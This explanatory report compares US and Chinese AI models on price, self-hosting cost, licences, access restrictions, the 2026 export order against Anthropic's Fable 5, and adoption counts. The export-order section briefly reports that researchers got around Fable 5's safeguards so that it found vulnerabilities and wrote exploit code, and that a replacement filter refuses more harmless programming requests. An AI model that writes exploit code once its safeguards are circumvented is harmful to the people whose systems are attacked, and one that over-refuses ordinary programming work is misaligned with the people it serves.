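GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's security puzzles, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%. At those rates, GPT-5.5 could cost 2.2 times as much per attempt as DeepSeek V4 Pro without costing more per puzzle solved. GPT-5.4 mini also solved 32%, so comparing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro by cost per attempt gives about the same result as comparing them by cost per puzzle solved.

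Findings about cost also go out of date quickly. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more than US models and performed worse (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI's 2026 test reversed the cost finding. By August, DeepSeek was charging $0.87 for V4 Pro's output, a quarter of the price CAISI had used, and it then raised the peak price to $3.96 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

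Artificial Analysis also publishes costs per task, which vary widely among Chinese models. In July 2026, DeepSeek's best model averaged $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Fable 5 $2.75, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Fable 5 cost nearly 70 times as much as DeepSeek's model, which was well below the frontier in ability, but only about three times as much as Kimi K3, which was much closer to Fable 5.

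OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports an even larger price difference, with Fable 5 costing more than 100 times as much as the V4 Flash model that DeepSeek released at the end of July. Two weeks later, DeepSeek raised Flash's output price from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak. If its other prices rose by the same proportion, the ratio fell to about 20 to 40.

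### Running the model on rented machines

The memory that self-hosting requires follows from the number and precision of the model's weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Labs often train models with 16 bits for each parameter. Developers can then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. By the same rule, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 TB. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that Moonshot rounded to 4 bits during the later stages of training, which let the model adapt to the rounding.

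Published files are slightly larger than the rule predicts. Doolpa's *DeepSeek V4 Preview Released* (2026) lists 865 GB for V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and 160 GB for V4 Flash, with 284 billion. That is 4.3 and 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because DeepSeek stores some weights more precisely than others. The computer also needs memory for the conversations in progress. DeepSeek publishes no hardware requirement for V4.1 Flash, which DataNorth calls a strange omission for a model whose selling point is efficiency.

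Renting beats paying per token once there are enough questions to cover the rent. With 730 hours in a month:

monthly rent = number of chips × hourly rent per chip × 730

break-even number of questions = monthly rent ÷ API cost per question

The table is based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour for a chip with 80 GB of memory. Actual rents vary with the provider and the contract, and doubling the rent doubles every figure. V4 Flash gets four chips, to leave memory for conversations. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 chips just for its weights, so it gets three standard servers of eight chips each.

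| What the charity rents | Monthly rent | Break-even against GPT-6 Luna | Against GPT-6.2 Sol | Against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip, for an 8-billion-parameter model | $1,460 | 3.7 million questions | 183,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 chips, for DeepSeek V4 Flash | $5,840 | 14.6 million | 730,000 | 183,000 |
| 24 chips, for Kimi K3 | $35,040 | 87.6 million | 4.4 million | 1.1 million |

At one million questions a month, the charity would pay slightly more to run the free Kimi K3 on rented machines than to use the best US model through an API. Running V4 Flash on rented machines would cost less than using Sol, which costs $8,000. Neither comparison accounts for differences in quality, and an 8-billion-parameter model is certainly no substitute for Astra.

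The charity could also pay another company to run an open model, rather than using a US lab or its own servers. On 26 November, V4 Flash cost $0.06 for input and $0.18 for output on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). At those prices, the farm service would cost $180 a month. Renting four chips to run the same model would be cheaper only above 32 million questions a month, and they would then have to generate about 6,200 tokens a second, day and night.

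Hosts can charge so little because they keep their machines busy. Answering one million questions a month takes an average of only 190 output tokens a second. Moonshot's own service writes about 62 tokens a second for a user of Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*), so the farm service would write an average of about three answers at a time on machines built to write many more. A host fills the spare capacity with other customers' work. An organisation that rents its own servers also needs people to secure, monitor and maintain them, which *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) gives as the reason most users don't want to self-host.

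The usual reason to self-host a large model is therefore privacy or control. But a small model that fits on a laptop the charity already owns costs only the electricity to run, and small models make up most downloads.

### Whether Chinese releases push US prices down

Many writers claim that Chinese open models push down US prices. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel argues that US labs would probably charge more if those models didn't exist. This is plausible, but bturtel offers no price data, and nobody can observe a market without the models. A good test would follow US prices in the weeks around each Chinese release and check whether they fell further for models with a close open rival than for models without one. The 2026 prices allow only a rough version of this test.

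When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, customers could take the same open weights to another host. Doubleword, a hosting company, sells V4 Flash output for $0.18 per million tokens, just over a quarter of the off-peak price DeepSeek set in August. DeepSeek retired the model from its own service in September (DeepSeek, 2026), but outside hosts still sell it. If the developer of a closed model raises prices or withdraws the model, customers cannot move it to another host.

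Outside hosts' prices are also some evidence against the claim that Chinese prices are artificially low. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that government subsidies probably help to keep DeepSeek's prices down. That may be true of DeepSeek's own service. But independent hosts were charging less than DeepSeek even before the August price rise, which suggests that V4 Flash really is cheap to run, unless they too are selling at a loss to win customers. Prices on OpenRouter are also unstable. The listed price of V4.1 Flash changed six times between 17 and 26 November, and the farm service's monthly bill would have ranged from about $130 to $525.

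Prices of the cheapest US models have fallen steeply. Shao and Graylin report that by early August OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which scored one point lower on the Artificial Analysis index, still cost 60% less per task. If the cut applied equally to input and output, Luna had previously cost $1 for input and $6 for output. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. The farm service's bill would have fallen from $4,500 to $900 and then to $400 in a few months. DeepSeek's prices rose over the same period, so the US model became the cheaper one.

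The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to pressure from DeepSeek, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run its models, as DeepSeek says it did with V4.1 Flash, or it may have been responding to other US labs. There is better evidence that Chinese releases influenced OpenAI's decision to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. bturtel notes that OpenAI admitted at the time that Chinese open models were part of the motive.

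Prices for the best US models have barely responded to Chinese competition. In July, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, unchanged since Opus 4.5, according to eesel. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best US models that month, but in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, double the price of its previous flagship, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1. The news site Forkast suggests both companies were protecting their profits before selling shares to the public.

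OpenAI and Anthropic cut their top prices by 20% in November, to $8 and $40. Google was then charging $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon under a temporary offer, so competition from an American rival explains the cut at least as well as competition from a Chinese one.

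## Who is allowed to use the models

A low price is no help to a customer whom the seller or a government shuts out. Anyone planning a service can check whether they may use a model in four steps:

1. Read the licence, for a downloaded model, or the terms of service, for a hosted one.
2. Look for the country on the provider's list of supported countries.
3. Read the provider's rules on customers' ownership or nationality.
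4. Look for government orders, from the provider's government and from the user's own.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can skip steps 2 and 3, because it has no provider. If it rents the same model from a cloud company, it needs all four steps, using the cloud company's list and rules rather than the developer's.

### Licences for downloadable models

According to its documentation, DeepSeek releases the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT licence, which software developers have used for decades. Anyone may use, alter, share and sell this material, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence. The licence sets no limit on the user's size, revenue, country or purpose. Customers of DeepSeek's own API accept a separate service agreement.

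Alibaba released its Qwen3 open-weight models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. The licence also lets users rely on any patents that contributors hold in the work, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this permission. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and added a usage policy of a few lines, which mainly requires users to obey the law.

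Google's terms for Gemma 3, from March 2025, prohibit a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same limits on the next user. Google also reserves the right to restrict any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. In 2026, it switched to the less restrictive Apache 2.0 license with Gemma 4.

Moonshot has moved in the opposite direction. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with one added condition about displaying the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, given in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model, for example through an API. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. The threshold counts all revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it even without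 any sales of Kimi. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

| Model | Licence | Conditions for large companies | Limits on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | None | Obey the law |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own terms | None | Google's list of prohibited uses |
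| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own licence | Hosts with over $20 million a year need an agreement; products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month must display "Kimi K3" | Obey the law |

K3's conditions for large companies would not apply to most public services. Suppose the farm-advice charity ran K3 on rented machines. The licence's exemption for internal use would not cover it, because farmers receive the model's answers. But the charity would not need the exemption. The licence does not treat an end-user product with the model built in, such as an advice app, as selling access to the model, and the charity has far fewer than 100 million users. It would not have to pay Moonshot or show a credit on the screen.

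The condition on hosts may still affect what the charity pays if it uses K3 through another company. Outside hosts undercut DeepSeek's price for V4 Flash, but on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, most of the seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter charged Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15 per million tokens (Willison (2026)). Moonshot's power to refuse an agreement could explain why they didn't charge less. But K3 is also so large that few companies can run it cheaply, so one day's prices can't show whether the condition was the reason.

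A licence applies to a particular release, and licences can differ within a model family. When Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in 2024, most sizes came under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion-parameter model was for research only, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed Alibaba's permission to use the 72-billion-parameter model. The terms can also depend on where a user gets the model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) page applies the company's own model agreement and trial terms to the version NVIDIA hosts, and lists the MIT licence only as additional information. A user who wants only the MIT terms can download the weights from DeepSeek.

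### Countries and owners

US labs' hosted services have restrictions that none of these licences contain. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries on a published list (OpenAI). The list is long and includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Burundi and the Central African Republic, but not Belarus or China. Accounts used from an unsupported country risk suspension, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, users who pay with a method from such a country will also be blocked.

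Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, which excludes more than a billion people from the models of two of the three US frontier labs. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Anthropic also looks at who owns the customer. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it complained that Chinese firms were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help intelligence agencies. It now refuses any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates. The rule depends on who owns the employer, not on the employee's nationality, so a British engineer at the London subsidiary of a Chinese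 group may not use Claude at work.

A provider can also restrict what permitted customers do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models and at first did not show users those limits. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible, but kept them in place.

### The order of 12 June 2026

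Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

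Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered foreign students, visiting doctors and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US permanent residents did not count as foreign.

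Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but not the sender's nationality. Its other Claude models stayed available.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick seems to have named the kind of risk that export law covers without giving the facts behind it.

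It later emerged that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report from foreign armies, because Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model that anyone can download.

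In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

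Before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated access to a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Fable 5's customers never receive its weights. The government could reply that a rival can distil a model from enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

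On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before it was switched off for about 19. Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its foreign Glasswing partners, so hospitals or banks abroad that wanted Mythos to protect their systems had to wait longer than Fable 5 users.

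Anthropic made concessions to get the licence requirement lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick warnings about misuse. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Relations have since improved, and in September Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

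### How foreign customers reacted

Many foreign politicians described the order as a "kill switch". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The direct damage was probably small, since few hospitals can have come to depend on a model in three days, and Opus 4.8 still worked. But customers were alarmed that the same thing could happen to a model they had used for years. Marc Warner, the technology chief of the consulting firm Accenture, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before.

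Chinese labs saw an opportunity. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). The model itself surely accounted for some of that rise. Japan's government suggested it might turn to OpenAI instead. OpenAI would have offered little protection, because on 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request.

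Companies' behaviour changed less than politicians' language. European firms still choose AI suppliers mainly on performance and value for money, according to analysts in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Several large firms spread the risk across suppliers. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside US and European models, and Renault works with models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Some US developers also felt let down after building apps on Fable 5. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying GLM 5.2 and Kimi that month, though its chief executive gave cost as the reason (The Information).

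### Restrictions on Chinese models

When people outside China can't use a Chinese model, their own government or employer has usually blocked it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025, and Italy's data protection authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended that February, and they resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes.

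Other governments restricted only their own staff, mainly because they were concerned that data would reach the Chinese state. In early 2025, Taiwan told its agencies not to use DeepSeek, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove its products and web services, and Texas banned it from state-issued devices. People in Australia and Texas could still use the app on their own phones.

These rules affect downloaded weights differently. Italy's order concerned the data that DeepSeek received, so it would not stop a hospital in Rome from running DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers, which would send the company nothing. The US defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, does cover downloaded copies. It directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts, even on their own servers. Members of Congress also introduced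 the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025, which would keep models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies generally.

Procurement rules also affect firms they don't name. A software company that wants to sell to both the Pentagon and schools may find it simplest to avoid DeepSeek in both products. The Information notes that the government would find it hard to prevent other US companies from using open models.

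### Why a downloaded model is harder to take away

A provider can withdraw a hosted model by no longer answering requests, as Anthropic did within hours in June. A downloaded model is a file on the user's own disk, and neither its developer nor a foreign government can delete it. This applies to both US and Chinese open-weight models. If Lutnick had issued his letter about gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025, copies in Berlin and Nairobi would have kept working. He would also have had a weaker legal case, because US export rules exempt software that is already widely published.

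A government can still forbid people to use a model they have downloaded, even if it can't delete their copy. A Pentagon contractor with DeepSeek's weights on its own server, for example, is not allowed to use the model for defence work. Downloading a model therefore protects people much better against decisions by foreign governments and AI companies than against decisions by their own government.

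Few organisations have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Most will pay a host, and a US cloud company must obey US orders whichever country's model it runs. Mayer Brown warns that, on the Commerce Department's reasoning in June, any company offering AI products from the cloud could face similar treatment. A Kenyan clinic that rents Kimi from a US cloud company therefore still depends on Washington, though unlike a Fable 5 customer it can move to a host in another country that has the same weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still control open models if they act at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are an obvious candidate, and US rules on chip exports already affect who can build them.

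Moonshot's licence also makes large hosts of K3 dependent on an agreement with a company in Beijing, and China has drafted export controls of its own. A charity that runs K3 itself does not need such an agreement.

**Updates.** A downloaded model does not update itself, so it has no information about a new crop disease or a changed drug guideline unless its owner trains it further or supplies current documents with each question. Anthropic could install its new filter for every Fable 5 user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which users may or may not install. The right to use a model's current weights also does not include a right to later versions. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, is closed.

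For a small organisation, the cheapest protection against being cut off by a provider may be to use whichever hosted model works best and keep a downloaded one in reserve. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash fit on a portable drive, and the organisation would pay for chips only if it lost its usual provider. It would have to test the spare model on real questions beforehand, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another. It would also have to find chips while the provider's other customers were looking for them too.

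## How many people and developers use the models

No one can directly count how many people use a downloadable model, so analysts use four indirect counts, which give different answers about who is ahead. Download counts can be far from the number of users. A charity that puts DeepSeek V4 Flash on a portable drive adds one download, even if that copy later answers a million farmers a month. A programmer whose test server fetches a small Qwen model every night adds 365 downloads a year, though perhaps nobody reads the output.

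| Count | What adds one to it | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A request for a model's files | China, because of Alibaba's Qwen |
| Derivatives | An adapted model that a developer publishes | China, because of Qwen |
| Tokens served | A token that passes through the marketplace OpenRouter | China, led by DeepSeek |
| Chatbot users | A person who uses an assistant in a given period | US products in most countries, Chinese ones in China |

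### Downloads

For the ATOM Report, Lambert and Brand selected about 1,500 language models that labs have released since ChatGPT. They left out image generators and the small models that index text for search, which can dominate the download totals. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures up to July 2025, and since then their own software has recorded each model's total every day.

Chinese models passed US ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, developers had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, US models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, US models had led Chinese models by 177 million downloads to 97 million.

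Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All other Chinese labs together have about 208 million, less than a third of the US figure, so the Chinese lead in downloads depends on one company.

The lead in downloads is also a lead in small models. About three quarters of the downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, while all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined had 32.8 million. Those six probably don't matter as much as Kimi, GLM, Nemotron and gpt-oss put together. Small models are cheap to run, and programmers load them repeatedly in automated tests. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. Some requests come from people with only a laptop or a phone, whom small models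 serve best, but the count doesn't separate them from automated requests.

Other errors make the count too low. A cloud company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from its copy. Developers in China can also download models from ModelScope, Alibaba's library, and Hugging Face's figures don't include those downloads.

Lambert and Brand also removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million to 428 million in the later months, and some of that growth may be noise that their earlier method would have caught. They say every other usage measure they have shows the same trend, which makes it unlikely that the lead itself is an artefact, though its size is less certain.

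Hugging Face's own figures, published in August 2026, show 2,045 million Qwen downloads so far that year (TNW, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). Google's models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million, according to Fortune (2026). The Qwen figure is about 290 million a month, nearly double the 154 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for February. Growth since February probably explains part of the difference, and the ATOM Report's narrower list of models may explain some of the rest.

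Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads in the same week, but reports disagreed about what the figure covered. A Bloomberg story in Fortune said all 3 billion came in the previous six months. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, credited the figure to Hugging Face, which had not published it. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) described it as a lifetime total across all platforms. Other download counts support a lifetime total. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* put Qwen at just over one billion downloads in January, and adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives slightly more than 3 billion.

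China's industry ministry gives a far larger number, more than 10 billion cumulative downloads for all Chinese open models by July 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). We can't compare it with the others without knowing which models and platforms the ministry included.

National shares also depend on how analysts count models with no clear nationality. Hugging Face (2026) found that models from individual users and groups without a geographic base accounted for about half of all downloads on its site over four years. A study described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* included such models in its total for popular new models. It attributed 44% of downloads to China, 28% to the US, and most of the rest to individuals and international groups. Lambert and Brand assign all their models to China, the US or Europe, so their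 national shares are higher.

### Comparing models of similar size

Because small models collect so many downloads, Lambert and Brand devised a Relative Adoption Metric that compares a model only with others of similar size and at the same age:

score = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 means the model is on course to be among the ten most downloaded in its class. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model in the class of 1 to 5 billion weights had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth-ranked model because a single very popular model can raise a class average roughly tenfold.

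Two US models did exceptionally well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. Among very large models, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 20 after a month, but its predecessor GLM 4.7 and DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1 while Lambert and Brand were scoring them.

The US models succeeded partly because competition was weak. Both models have about 120 billion weights, and in late May 2026 the four most downloaded models after gpt-oss-120b in its size class were all Mistral models from 2024. Chinese labs' flagships were mostly much larger. Zhang reports that in the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model Chinese labs released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the largest US one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months.

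The size of gpt-oss-120b probably helped too. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which a hospital or university department can afford. US labs publish fewer strong open models than Chinese labs do, but these two meet a need among medium-sized institutions.

The metric doesn't filter out automated downloads, and it can miss models that become popular late. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 in its early months, but by late May it had 16 million downloads and ranked fourth in its class.

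### Derivatives

Publishing an adapted model takes more effort than downloading one, so derivatives are better evidence that a developer used the weights. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its publisher names one of their 1,500 models as its parent and more than five people or programs have downloaded it. They exclude copies that were only converted to another file format. Chinese models were the parents of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen's share in February 2026 was 69%, leaving about 1% for all other Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

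Estimates of how many Qwen derivatives exist differ almost threefold.

| Who counted | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Spring 2026 | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| KrASIA, citing Hugging Face | January 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |

The two Hugging Face reports are consistent with each other. Constellation Research quotes the August report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the spring figure would have grown to about 140,000 by the end of July, and Qwen would need another two years to reach Alibaba's number. The higher counts must therefore use a wider definition, perhaps including every model with Qwen in its tags, or models on other platforms.

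Hugging Face also counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, more than half of Qwen's total. Qwen's lead is larger among new derivatives, where its share is 69%. The total includes everything developers have published over the years, so it changes much more slowly than the monthly share.

The best national study is from South Korea, where Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, wrote it for a private think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea. *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026) reports that Choi examined 7,939 language models that 1,993 Korean accounts had published on Hugging Face. Of the 1,845 published between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on US models and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

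Qwen again accounts for most of the Chinese share, with 864 of the 1,845 models. DeepSeek had 19, though ordinary Koreans are much more likely to have heard of it than of Qwen. Google's Gemma had 14.7% and Meta's Llama 13.8% (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*).

Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reported the same figures under a headline about "services". But Choi counted uploaded models. A student's weekend experiment counts as much as a bank's customer assistant, and a bank that adapts Qwen and keeps the result private adds nothing. (Scientific papers and projects in Africa that name their model are better evidence of what people do with it.)

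Choi's other evidence gives a very different picture of Korean business:

- None of 102 small and medium-sized firms said they were using Chinese AI services, according to 李 and 唐 (2026), in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*.
- The public code of 36 large companies contained no mention of Chinese models, whereas 14 of 57 individual developers had code that involved them.
- No Chinese service was among the ten most used chatbot apps in July.

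Firms said their main reasons for avoiding Chinese models were data leaks (80%) and opaque handling of personal information (68%), ahead of poor quality (31%).

The survey probably understates Chinese models' role. A firm that runs Qwen on its own machines may not think of it as a Chinese AI service, and managers don't always know which model their supplier uses. An official at a Korean AI company told Moon that the company mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for high-traffic services. Naver Cloud, one of the country's biggest technology firms, lost its place in a government programme to build independent Korean models because it had used components from Qwen. Korean use of Chinese models is largely invisible to the people who use the finished products.

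### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts measure use more directly than downloads, since every question and answer adds to them. Most companies keep their counts private. OpenRouter publishes its own, and journalists often treat its figures as a measure of AI use worldwide.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly token totals for the ten most used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These totals exclude Claude, Gemini and the closed GPT models. With closed models included, Chinese open models had a share of nearly 30%, according to a report covered in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

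Counting only the top ten models can also make a company's share appear to be zero when its models are still in use. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August because no Llama model was in the top ten. Yet developers had downloaded one 2024 version of Llama 152 million times by May 2026. Shares can also change sharply because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens in January.

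More recent figures have a similar problem. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, with 86.7 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for US models. The other 66 trillion, or 39%, are assigned to neither country. The five leading models, all Chinese, add up to 81.8 trillion, which leaves only 4.9 trillion for all other Chinese models on the site. The national totals therefore seem to cover only the ten or so most popular models. If so, US use spread over many smaller models would be in the unassigned 39%.

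This also casts doubt on the growth figures. Chu reported that Chinese use rose 51% in a week and US use 17%, while the total rose less than 4%. All three can be true only if the unassigned part of the total shrank by about 26 trillion tokens. Much of the apparent growth therefore probably came from a change in which models made the list.

Token counts also don't show how many people use a model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens that week. If a farmer's question takes 2,000 tokens, that would be 20 billion questions, or more than two for every person on Earth, so most of the traffic must come from software agents.

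OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who compare prices and switch freely. Its figures are good evidence that these developers now choose Chinese models for a great deal of work. The figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and people who use those companies' apps.

### People who use chatbots

Most people use AI through an app rather than by downloading a model or using OpenRouter, and outside China the app is usually American. Microsoft's researchers estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use by country in the second half of 2025. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that the three highest shares were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, with Russia around 43%. By these estimates, DeepSeek had a majority in only two countries and remained rare in North America and Europe.

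DeepSeek did best where people had little choice. OpenAI does not serve China or Belarus, and Belarus and Cuba both had few AI users. DeepSeek's app is free, and its share was higher in many places where Chinese phones with DeepSeek as the default chatbot are common. In Africa, use was two to four times as high as in other regions, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek could still trail ChatGPT there, since a multiple of a very small share can still be small.

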